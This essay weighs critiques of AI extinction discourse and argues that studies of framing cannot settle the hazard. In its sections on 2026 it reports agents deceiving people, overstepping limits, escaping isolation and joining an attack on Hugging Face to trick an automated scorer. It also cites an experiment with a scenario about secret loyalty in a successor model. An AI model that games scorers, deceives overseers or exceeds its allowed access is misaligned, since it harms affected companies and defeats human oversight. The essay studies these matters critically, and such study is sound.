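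The standard form of the extinction argument doesn't mention experience either. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a version that the philosophers Müller and Cannon set out in premises. One premise is that "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals", and the conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon believe the argument is flawed because "intelligence" can mean either skill at reaching given goals or something more general. Häggström replies that the argument survives. A sceptic who won this dispute would damage the case for extinction, because the argument needs the disputed premise. Proving that no machine will ever be conscious would not affect the argument.

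Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes intelligence as doing the right thing in the circumstances, which requires no inner life. Westerstrand and colleagues object that this idea goes back to devices like the thermostat and tempts people to treat things as persons. That may be true, but a device with no inner life can still cause harm, as when a faulty thermostat lets the pipes freeze.

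They come close to granting the point when they write that if people put AI in charge of deploying the atomic bomb, "in that case AI would be an existential risk". They mean that the people would be responsible, which is fair. But an AI with access to the bomb could end the world through one bad decision, even without a mind.

Their remark about language models is the only step that concerns what machines can do. If such systems could never plan or carry out a long task, that would count heavily against the danger. In 2024 a reasonable person could still believe this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from an organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to verify. The agents can plainly write the software, though people can still argue about whether they understand it.

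Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, reaches a similar verdict in a similar way. Rehak examines common stories about AI, including its supposed agency, autonomy and truthfulness, and concludes that extinction by an uncontrollable superintelligence is not "to be expected". This conclusion rests on the view that AI systems get their aims from outside and have no internal picture of their situation, so they "can neither lie nor con". Rehak uses this view well to argue that the organisations deploying a system must answer for what it does. But it offers little reassurance about the danger, because the usual worry starts with goals that come from outside. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* includes the view that the biggest threat is probably an AI that wipes people out incidentally while pursuing an objective it already has.

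### Sincerity and legitimacy

Westerstrand and colleagues test truthfulness by looking at what speakers stand to gain. Sam Altman warned about AGI while leading OpenAI, whose mission is to build it and which lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. Elon Musk signed the call for a pause while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction at the United Nations in September 2023 and called it an "expert consensus". His government was trying at the time to make Britain a "global AI superpower".

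Some of this work is right that hundreds of signatures don't make a consensus, and close reading is the right way to show that a minister has left out experts who disagree. OpenAI's lobbying is also better evidence about motives than wording is, because it lets us compare what the company did with what it said, but it is evidence only about OpenAI. Sincerity is a quality of a person speaking on a particular occasion, so it can't be attributed to an argument that thousands of people have made.

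Westerstrand and colleagues partly accept this. They write that some speakers may genuinely believe in the danger, and that without access to people's motivations they can draw only limited conclusions. Yet they still say that the extinction argument fails all three tests, when their concession should have kept them from including truthfulness. Oddly, their example of a sincere speaker is the Google engineer who thought that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Believing that a chatbot has feelings is different from fearing that AI will kill everyone, so the example works only for someone who already conflates consciousness with danger.

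On rightness, Westerstrand and colleagues argue that the extinction argument depends on Western liberal norms and on longtermism. They cite the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who found that the case for longtermism may depend on a willingness to base decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends AI safety by counting the people of the distant future. But extinction would also kill everyone now alive, in the West and elsewhere, so a person can want to prevent it without holding any view about the distant future. Westerstrand and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that OpenAI relied on low-paid workers in Kenya to label data, and ask why Western norms should settle what such systems are for. That question deserves an answer whatever the chance of extinction.

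A philosopher can assess whether an argument is true without asking whether its supporters are sincere. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs three popular arguments that play down the danger. It treats the identity of the people who made the arguments as having "little or no relevance", leaving only the premises to assess.

### Eighty-one papers on uncontrollable AI

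In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) judge the literature on uncontrollable AI, looking for the unstated assumptions that make its scenarios seem plausible. (Bareis also co-wrote the study of four national AI strategies.) The three included only peer-reviewed papers because they expected indexed journals to have scrutinised the arguments. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large academic databases, for papers that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI".

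| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results (159 from Scopus, 74 from Web of Science) | 233 |
| After removing 45 duplicates | 188 |
| After checking abstracts for relevance | 110 |
| After reading in full and dropping 29 more | 81 |

At least two of the three researchers read each paper in the final sample, using a shared coding sheet. They recorded how it defined AI and connected it with existential risk, how it handled time and probability, and which material, economic, institutional and social conditions it discussed. They have published the list of papers.

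Many authors define AI by comparing it with people, through the Turing test, games or benchmarks. Many also link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One expects AI to develop motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues rightly object that these authors assume such states without showing how a machine would acquire them. Some believers in the hazard evidently confuse having a mind with being dangerous, as some critics do.

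The objection doesn't affect authors whose arguments don't rely on consciousness. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whom the review cites several times, assumes only that dangerous systems would need to surpass people in some strategically important fields, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues also criticise this approach, as an engineer's view that describes people and machines in the same terms. That may be a fair criticism of a theory of human nature, but it gives no reason to think that a system able to out-hack every human defender would be safe. Some of their examples are also marginal to the debate. One of the papers they quote for equating intelligent machines with sentient ones applies the ideas of the theologian Romano Guardini to technology.

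Bareis and colleagues found estimates of timing throughout the papers they studied. Several papers cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061, and Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues warn that such figures carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn authors into experts on the future. This is a useful warning against false precision, but it doesn't show that any particular figure is wrong. To learn that, a reader has to check how the author arrived at it. Not all the calculations support alarm. In one of the papers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models could make a catastrophe less likely.

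Bareis and colleagues report that "almost no contribution" discusses the chips, money and politics on which AI development depends. They name a few exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth in AI's abilities will run into resource constraints and the laws of physics, Leggett compares uncontrollable AI with an economy that already manipulates people for profit, and Singler studies stories of an AI apocalypse. Their own account suggests there are other exceptions. They report that Turchin ties the chance of a breakthrough to the number of researchers, and so to funding. They also report that Hanson and Yudkowsky argue that progress doesn't depend mainly on hardware, which means the two discussed hardware, whether or not they were right. The reviewers had 81 papers and a coding sheet, so they could easily have counted the exceptions, but they give no figures for this or any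 other finding.

### From missing conditions to "wishful worries"

The review concludes that the futures in these papers are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. The phrase comes from Brock, who used it for problems "it would be nice to have", as opposed to the real agonies of the present.

To draw this conclusion from the omissions, Bareis and colleagues need a further premise, that the missing conditions make loss of control unlikely. Some of them would, such as a shortage of advanced chips, which would slow AI development. Others have the opposite effect. Companies in a race have less time for safety tests, and abundant investment pays for larger models, so an author who leaves out money and politics may have understated the danger. The omissions show that the papers are incomplete, but only a study of chips, capital and competition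 could show whether they overstate or understate the danger.

Thorstad's argument, which cites slower growth in hardware and falling research productivity, is the closest the review comes to a study of the hazard itself. Anyone can check that evidence, and its strength doesn't depend on how much the other 80 papers discuss politics. The part of the review that bears on the hazard therefore comes from one paper, and the reading of the corpus adds nothing to it. Thorstad also argues only against runaway growth in machine intelligence, but a system could become dangerous through years of ordinary progress.

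Calling a scenario "implausible" can mean that its author argued for it badly or that it is unlikely to happen, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Reading papers can reveal bad arguments, but the verdict is about what policymakers should expect. Bareis and colleagues themselves say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures.

On a more modest reading, they mean only that the danger doesn't deserve priority, but even that claim requires some idea of its probability. They give the usual formula for risk, the size of the loss times its probability, and note how hard it is to apply here. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. A government may have good reasons not to decide by expected deaths alone, but it can't rank the danger without knowing which of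 these figures is closer to the truth.

The choice of databases also limits the verdict. Bareis and colleagues exclude blogs, books and commentaries, although they cite an earlier review which found that these dominate the debate. The corpus also lacks preprints, forum posts and company reports, where much technical research on AI safety first appears. The search terms narrowed the corpus further, because researchers can write about how models cheat in tests without using the words "existential risk". The corpus therefore probably favours people who write about extinction over people who run experiments. It also ends 16 months before the review came out in January 2026.

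Bareis and colleagues admit that their databases do not cover all publications or, it seems, all scientific views in the field. They have in mind critics, who appear to publish elsewhere, but the databases could just as well be missing the best evidence for the danger. The study supports the conclusion that the indexed literature up to 2024 was often poorly argued.

They also offer a checklist for readers of this literature. One useful item is the question of what would count as proof that humanity had lost control. Other items concern metaphors, tone and the authors' interests, and a warning could do badly on all of these and still be correct.

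### Checking the argument against events

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, asks directly whether the predicted events have begun to happen. He criticizes two publications from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and traces both to an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good began in 1965 and Bostrom later developed. In this argument, a machine learns to improve itself in ever faster cycles (an intelligence explosion), becomes superintelligent, and then pursues goals that kill people (lethal misalignment). El Louadi compares each step with the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds that nobody had observed any of them.

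El Louadi reports that models' attempts to improve themselves produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, that human researchers devised every major new design, and that performance rose smoothly with computing power and data. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about the hazard because it concerns the models themselves. The article also argues that talk of extinction is an ideological distraction from corporate power, relying largely on statements by Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff. Its case against the danger does not depend on that argument.

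The two graphs are weaker than they look. One shows the "observed" fall in models' loss, a measure of their prediction errors, and finds no sudden acceleration. But El Louadi didn't plot measured losses. The line combines the growth in computing power used for training with a known rule that relates computing power to loss. If computing power C grows exponentially at rate g, and loss L follows a power law, then

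C = C₀e^(gt) and L = aC^(−b)

log L = log(aC₀^(−b)) − bgt

The second line is straight whatever happens in the laboratories, so even if AI had begun inventing much better training methods in 2024, this graph could not have shown it.

The other graph compares rising research spending, from 52 billion dollars a year to a projected 250 billion, with shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Models gained 16.1 points in 2021 and 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi takes this as a sign of diminishing returns, but gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 per cent.

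Some of the sourcing is also poor. El Louadi quotes "McKenzie et al. (2025)" as concluding, after an exhaustive review, that the explosion hypothesis appears irrelevant under current training methods, but the reference list has no such entry. The claim that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year has no source.

A harder question is how much sixty years without an explosion can prove. El Louadi admits that the data do not "rule out future acceleration" but still calls for "a Bayesian update toward skepticism". The size of that update depends on how strongly the theory predicted that something would be visible by now. Suppose someone starts out thinking the theory as likely to be true as false. If it gave an 80 per cent chance of visible self-improvement by 2025, it gave a 20 per cent chance of seeing nothing, and seeing nothing reduces its probability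 to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

If the theory implied only a 5 per cent chance of visible signs by then, the same calculation with 0.95 instead of 0.2 gives 0.49, so the person has learned almost nothing.

Good's theory is closer to the second case. The intelligence explosion he described starts only once a machine is better than people at designing machines, and no such machine existed in those sixty years. *AI 2027* predicted superhuman AI around 2027, so that main prediction was not yet due. El Louadi's evidence counts more against anyone who expected early signs of self-improvement in the models of 2023 to 2025.

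### What 2026 added

A strength of El Louadi's argument is that later events can disprove it, and some of it is already out of date. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. However, METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

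In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the earlier explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test. It also reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major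 AI companies.

El Louadi wrote that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in AI. That claim is hard to maintain after July, when hundreds of agents divided up the work on a plan that no person had approved. El Louadi was also reassured by sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users, seeing it as a sign that models defer too much to people. But the July agents were also seeking approval, in the form of a passing score, and they entered another company's computers to get it.

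The investigation contains no evidence of an intelligence explosion or of a wish to harm people. OpenAI defined its scope and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), asked for an analysis only of the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days on the company's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

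People who accept these findings still disagree about what they mean. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a "major warning shot" and might be the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments. A sceptic could reply that the agents were trying to get a good mark and showed no sign of seeking power. Predicting extinction or safety from July's events requires an argument about how the abilities and motives of later systems will develop, and about whether people will be able to control them.

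The methods of this investigation resemble those of discourse analysis. The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They sorted the messages into categories, acknowledged that their classifier confused two of them, and looked for the reasons agents gave for joining in. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

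Here a claim about the texts bears directly on the hazard, because the agents wrote the texts and used them to organise the attack. An agent's written reasoning may still not reveal what drives its behaviour. But the next investigation could benefit from researchers who have spent years separating what speakers say from why they say it.

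## Whether findings about framing count for or against the hazard

Most researchers who analyse talk about AI don't try to judge the hazard, and some explain why. Bareis and Katzenbach take their reason from Vincent Mosco, who studied myths about the early internet and wrote that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". A myth lives as long as people find hope or meaning in it, so Mosco asked why they need it. Barkett, whose reason is political, writes that the point "is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong", and asks what institutions would let outsiders contest their visions rather than whether their forecasts are accurate.

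Both choices are legitimate. A historian can explain why newspaper readers in 1910 feared the tail of Halley's comet without knowing what gas was in it. But the historian would need to know about the gas to call the fear groundless.

### How a verdict comes back in

Bareis and Katzenbach don't follow Mosco's rule. Their example of a myth is the "apparently always imminent" arrival of general AI, a phrase that suggests it will never come. In their conclusion, they write that recent advances in AI "are severely hyped" and that governments add to the hype when they should be "soberly assessing the risks and potentials". Like any claim of hype, this needs evidence from outside the texts.

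Barkett makes a similar mistake in calling Amodei's essay a "simulation of scientific rigor". As evidence, Barkett points out that Amodei's estimates of how much AI could speed up biology range from tenfold to a thousandfold and are not based on a model. This shows that the estimates are rough, but a rough estimate can be honest and turn out to be right.

"Speculative" can mean either that nobody has observed the thing yet, which is true of every forecast, or that the forecast has poor support. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue against "speculative dogmatism", and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) use "speculative" in both senses as they reach their verdict.

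Rehak handles this better by openly asking how well each narrative matches current research, separately from asking about its assumptions and political consequences. Rehak's answers may be wrong, but readers can see which ones depend on facts about machines and check those.

### A forecast can be a myth and still come true

The government AI strategies of 2017 and 2018 are a good test of what "myth" implies. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments created "a myth of a radical break" by presenting AI as an unprecedented revolution and leaving out the people and institutions whose decisions produce it. The Chinese government predicted that AI would profoundly change society and called it the "core driving force for a new round of industrial transformation". Macron said in March 2018 that the revolution was already happening, not 50 or 60 years away.

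Much of this has since come true. Agents now complete the long software projects that METR described, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. Macron was early, speaking more than four years before ChatGPT arrived. It is still unclear whether the new technologies can improve nearly every part of life, as Trump hoped. The forecasts were vague enough to come true easily, so the forecasters deserve only modest credit.

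Bareis and Katzenbach may still be right about the texts. A leader can hide the human choices that shape a technology and still correctly predict that it will change the world. Bareis and Katzenbach could plausibly add that government money helped to fulfil the forecasts, but that would not make the forecasts wrong.

Many other forecasts in the same style have failed, including some that preceded the AI winters. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that their scheme may also fit nanotechnology, quantum computing and bioengineering. If leaders describe every new technology as a radical break, the description does not help identify which ones will be.

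### From interest to falsity

Some critics explain why people warn about AI and treat the explanation as a refutation. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, includes several examples. One speaker argues that talk of existential risk reflects "male status anxiety rather than objective risk assessment". Two others trace public fear to fiction and culture "rather than" to a rational assessment of the risks. In using "rather than", the speakers assume that a fear can't have both a cultural source and a good reason.

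Philosophers call inferring that a claim is false from its origin the genetic fallacy, and it is easy to commit even when the observation about the origin is true. Bender (2026) points out that "artificial intelligence" was "a marketing term" even in the grant proposal that introduced it, for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. That is a fair point about the name, but the name doesn't show whether AI is hazardous, just as a drug's brand name doesn't show whether the drug works.

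The most common version of the argument concerns money and power:

1. The speakers gain if people believe their warning.
2. They would give the warning whether or not the hazard was real.
3. So the fact that they give it is no evidence that the hazard is real.
4. A claim without evidence is probably false.
5. So the hazard is probably not real.

The first premise is true of some speakers. A company that warns about its own product may look powerful and responsible, but it also invites regulation. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six co-authors observe that tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down. The premise is weaker still for people with nothing to sell. Rendall and colleagues note that many experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were independent of industry. Academics can gain grants and attention by warning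 about AI, but also by working on many other subjects.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. A roofer who profits from finding leaks may still be reporting a real one. To show that speakers would give the warning whether or not the hazard was real, a critic needs evidence about their conduct, such as what they said before they had anything to gain. If the critic has that evidence, the third step follows.

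The fourth step is mistaken because even if one group of speakers provides no evidence, there may be other evidence, such as experiments, incidents and arguments, that doesn't depend on trusting them.

A calculation makes the mistake easier to see. Suppose a reader has weighed everything except the warning and gives the hazard a 10 per cent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the warning changes the odds like this:

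new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the hazard is real / chance of the warning if it is not)

The figures below are invented.

| What guides the speaker | Chance of a warning if the hazard is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly evidence | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Mostly interest | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 13% |
| Only interest | 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |

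In the first row, the new odds are 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 / (4 + 9), or about 0.31. In the last row, the warning is worthless, so the reader should ignore it and return to the 10 per cent supported by the other evidence, not to zero.

A critic could push the figure below 10 per cent only by showing that a warning is more likely when the hazard is not real. That could be the case, because a company that knew its product was deadly might keep quiet, so a public warning could be a sign that the company wasn't worried. If the chance of a warning were 40 per cent with a real hazard and 80 per cent without one, the probability that the hazard is real would fall to about 5 per cent. But the critic would need evidence of how companies treat alarming findings, and showing that they profit from warnings isn't enough.

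### When framing does bear on the hazard

Research on discourse can still change a reasonable reader's estimate, for example by showing that several warnings come from the same source. If two people reach their views independently and each gives a warning with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, or a probability of 64 per cent. If the second person merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 31 per cent, where the first warning put it. Ahmed and colleagues found people in AI safety learning from the same forums and career advice, so signatories who are independent of industry may still not be independent of one another.

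Research can also reveal that a forecaster has overlooked an alternative. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the critic Julia Powles, who complains that people always want to fix AI systems and "never to use a different system or no system at all". An omission like this can distort a probability. Suppose a forecaster considers only a world in which companies race to build powerful AI and puts the chance of catastrophe there at 20 per cent. An analyst notices that a coordinated slowdown never appears in the forecast. If a slowdown is as likely as a race and carries a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, the overall figure is

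0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

The correction could also go the other way. If the forecaster had overlooked a path with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, the overall figure would be 30 per cent. A discourse analyst can find the missing path, but someone else has to estimate how likely and how dangerous it is.

Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument of this kind, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Its supporters hold that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, and that the first is to follow Steven Pinker's advice, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think supporters who rely on later chances, such as switching the system off, underestimate what a superintelligence could do. They find the first chance more promising but doubt that developers would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop, and they note that no leading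 lab joined the pause proposed in 2023. OpenAI has since paused parts of its frontier development and proposed shared limits, which gives somewhat less reason for that doubt, although the labs have not agreed on limits.

Another argument in the paper is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so society could deal with those and spend little on takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that someone may have to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Both arguments concern the danger and what people could do about it, unlike an argument about who profits from a warning.

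How people talk about AI can also change the risk itself. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race and of an actual race, including an incentive to cut corners. Rendall and colleagues develop the idea, arguing that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but may feel compelled to if Americans insist that a race is under way. A race would leave less time for alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend), encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

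Some officials openly accept alignment risks for the sake of speed. Lawfare quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was ordering the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of systems, so the rhetoric accompanied a decision, though he might have made the same decision without it. Other American decisions fit the rhetoric less well. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do.

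If race rhetoric has the effect its critics fear, then a finding that people frame AI as a race is evidence for the hazard, even though those spreading the rhetoric mostly want to build AI faster.

### Talk that trains the machines

Talk about AI may also affect AI systems directly, because developers train language models on text that includes articles and stories about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the material about AI. For some models, the researchers added millions of synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

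They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned choice. In one, the model had to decide whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' aims or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. The added documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
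|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most talk of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary talk about AI seems to have made the models worse. The filter also removed general discussion of AI and fiction about hostile machines such as HAL 9000, so this doesn't show that existential-risk writers are to blame. The extra documents about bad behaviour raised the rate by six points on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. After Tice and colleagues trained all the models further to act as assistants, the model trained with those documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

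The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which lasted through the further training. Afterwards, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the effect on advanced agents may differ. The results give developers a reason to add examples of AI behaving well, but only weakly support keeping quiet about danger. If warnings do make models more dangerous, that is a drawback of giving them, but the warnings may still be true.

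### The same tests for sceptics and accelerationists

People who want AI development to go faster also have interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes Andreessen, who invests in AI, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that many prominent promoters of the race "stand to benefit from it directly", for instance through investments and looser regulation.

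By the reasoning in the table of warnings, this is a reason to give Andreessen's word less weight, but not to conclude that Chinese dominance is unlikely or harmless. The evidence about China's conduct is the stronger part of the case against the race story. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reports critics' claims that the story exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests. Comparing Chinese and American models could test the first claim, but the second could be true even if the models were equally good.

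Accelerationists can overlook alternatives too. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of the lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that his argument assumes China would not start a preventive war and the United States would choose to use its lead for safety.

The same reasoning applies to sceptics of existential risk. Nick Clegg dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculative while he was president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI and has an interest in light regulation, so his reassurance is no more reliable than a rival's warning. If he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, the reader's estimate should stay at 10 per cent in this case too.

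An essay in Noema, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, contrasts the suffering that AI causes now with a superintelligence that "remains theoretical". The contrast is accurate, but a danger can be theoretical until it occurs. Reassurance, like warnings, may also change the risk. It could lead companies to neglect safety work or reduce the excitement that draws investment into AI.

Believers in the hazard commit the genetic fallacy too. In *Why They Disagree*, six speakers argue that complacency and denial delay AI safety. Some sceptics may well be complacent, but others have arguments, and calling them complacent or in denial doesn't answer those arguments.

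### The argument that risk talk distracts

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction often leave the steps of their argument unstated. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

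For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were also prominent in other industries' debates long before anyone worried about superintelligence. The paper finds little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive, for example, publicly called the biased images produced by its Gemini model "unacceptable".

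Their evidence on politicians is similar. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers.

They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention is not always a fixed quantity. They cite Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while concern about extinction rose. They allow for some distraction. For example, a company worried about bias might spend its time cleaning training data, while one worried about extinction might think that pointless. They conclude that the distraction argument "lacks empirical support".

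That conclusion is fair, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support it. But most of the evidence consists of single examples, and one governor's decisions can't show what legislators do in general. Grunewald's analysis is a 2023 blog post, so the question about money and staff for present harms remains open.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. A reader who concludes that a claim is false because its author has an interest in it would have to dismiss the paper. It is better to check the paper's premises, most of which concern public events.

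Even a sound distraction argument would not change how likely the hazard is. It would only give governments a reason to divide their attention differently.

### What the truth of a forecast leaves open

Analysts who set truth aside have a good defence, because deciding which futures get attention is political whatever the truth. Suppose everyone agreed that AI had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a catastrophe. People would still have to settle how much to give up to reduce it, who should make the sacrifice, and who should decide. Measuring the hazard more precisely would not settle those questions. Bareis and colleagues are right that a judgement of plausibility "(de-)legitimizes political attention to certain futures", and citizens have reason to ask who makes that judgement for them.

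In Barkett's example, Altman and Amodei both promise benefits to poor countries, and Amodei suggests that sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's current income per head within a decade. The people who live there had no part in deciding what kind of AI to build or which risks to accept for it, and their complaint about this would be just as reasonable if every forecast in Amodei's essay came true.

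The defence justifies studying framing without studying the hazard, but not deciding policy that way. Barkett concedes that people can't deliberate about trade-offs they don't know about, and that even the developers of advanced AI are uncertain what their systems can do. The kind of public forum Barkett wants would therefore need to hear from people who test those systems as well as people who analyse the essays.
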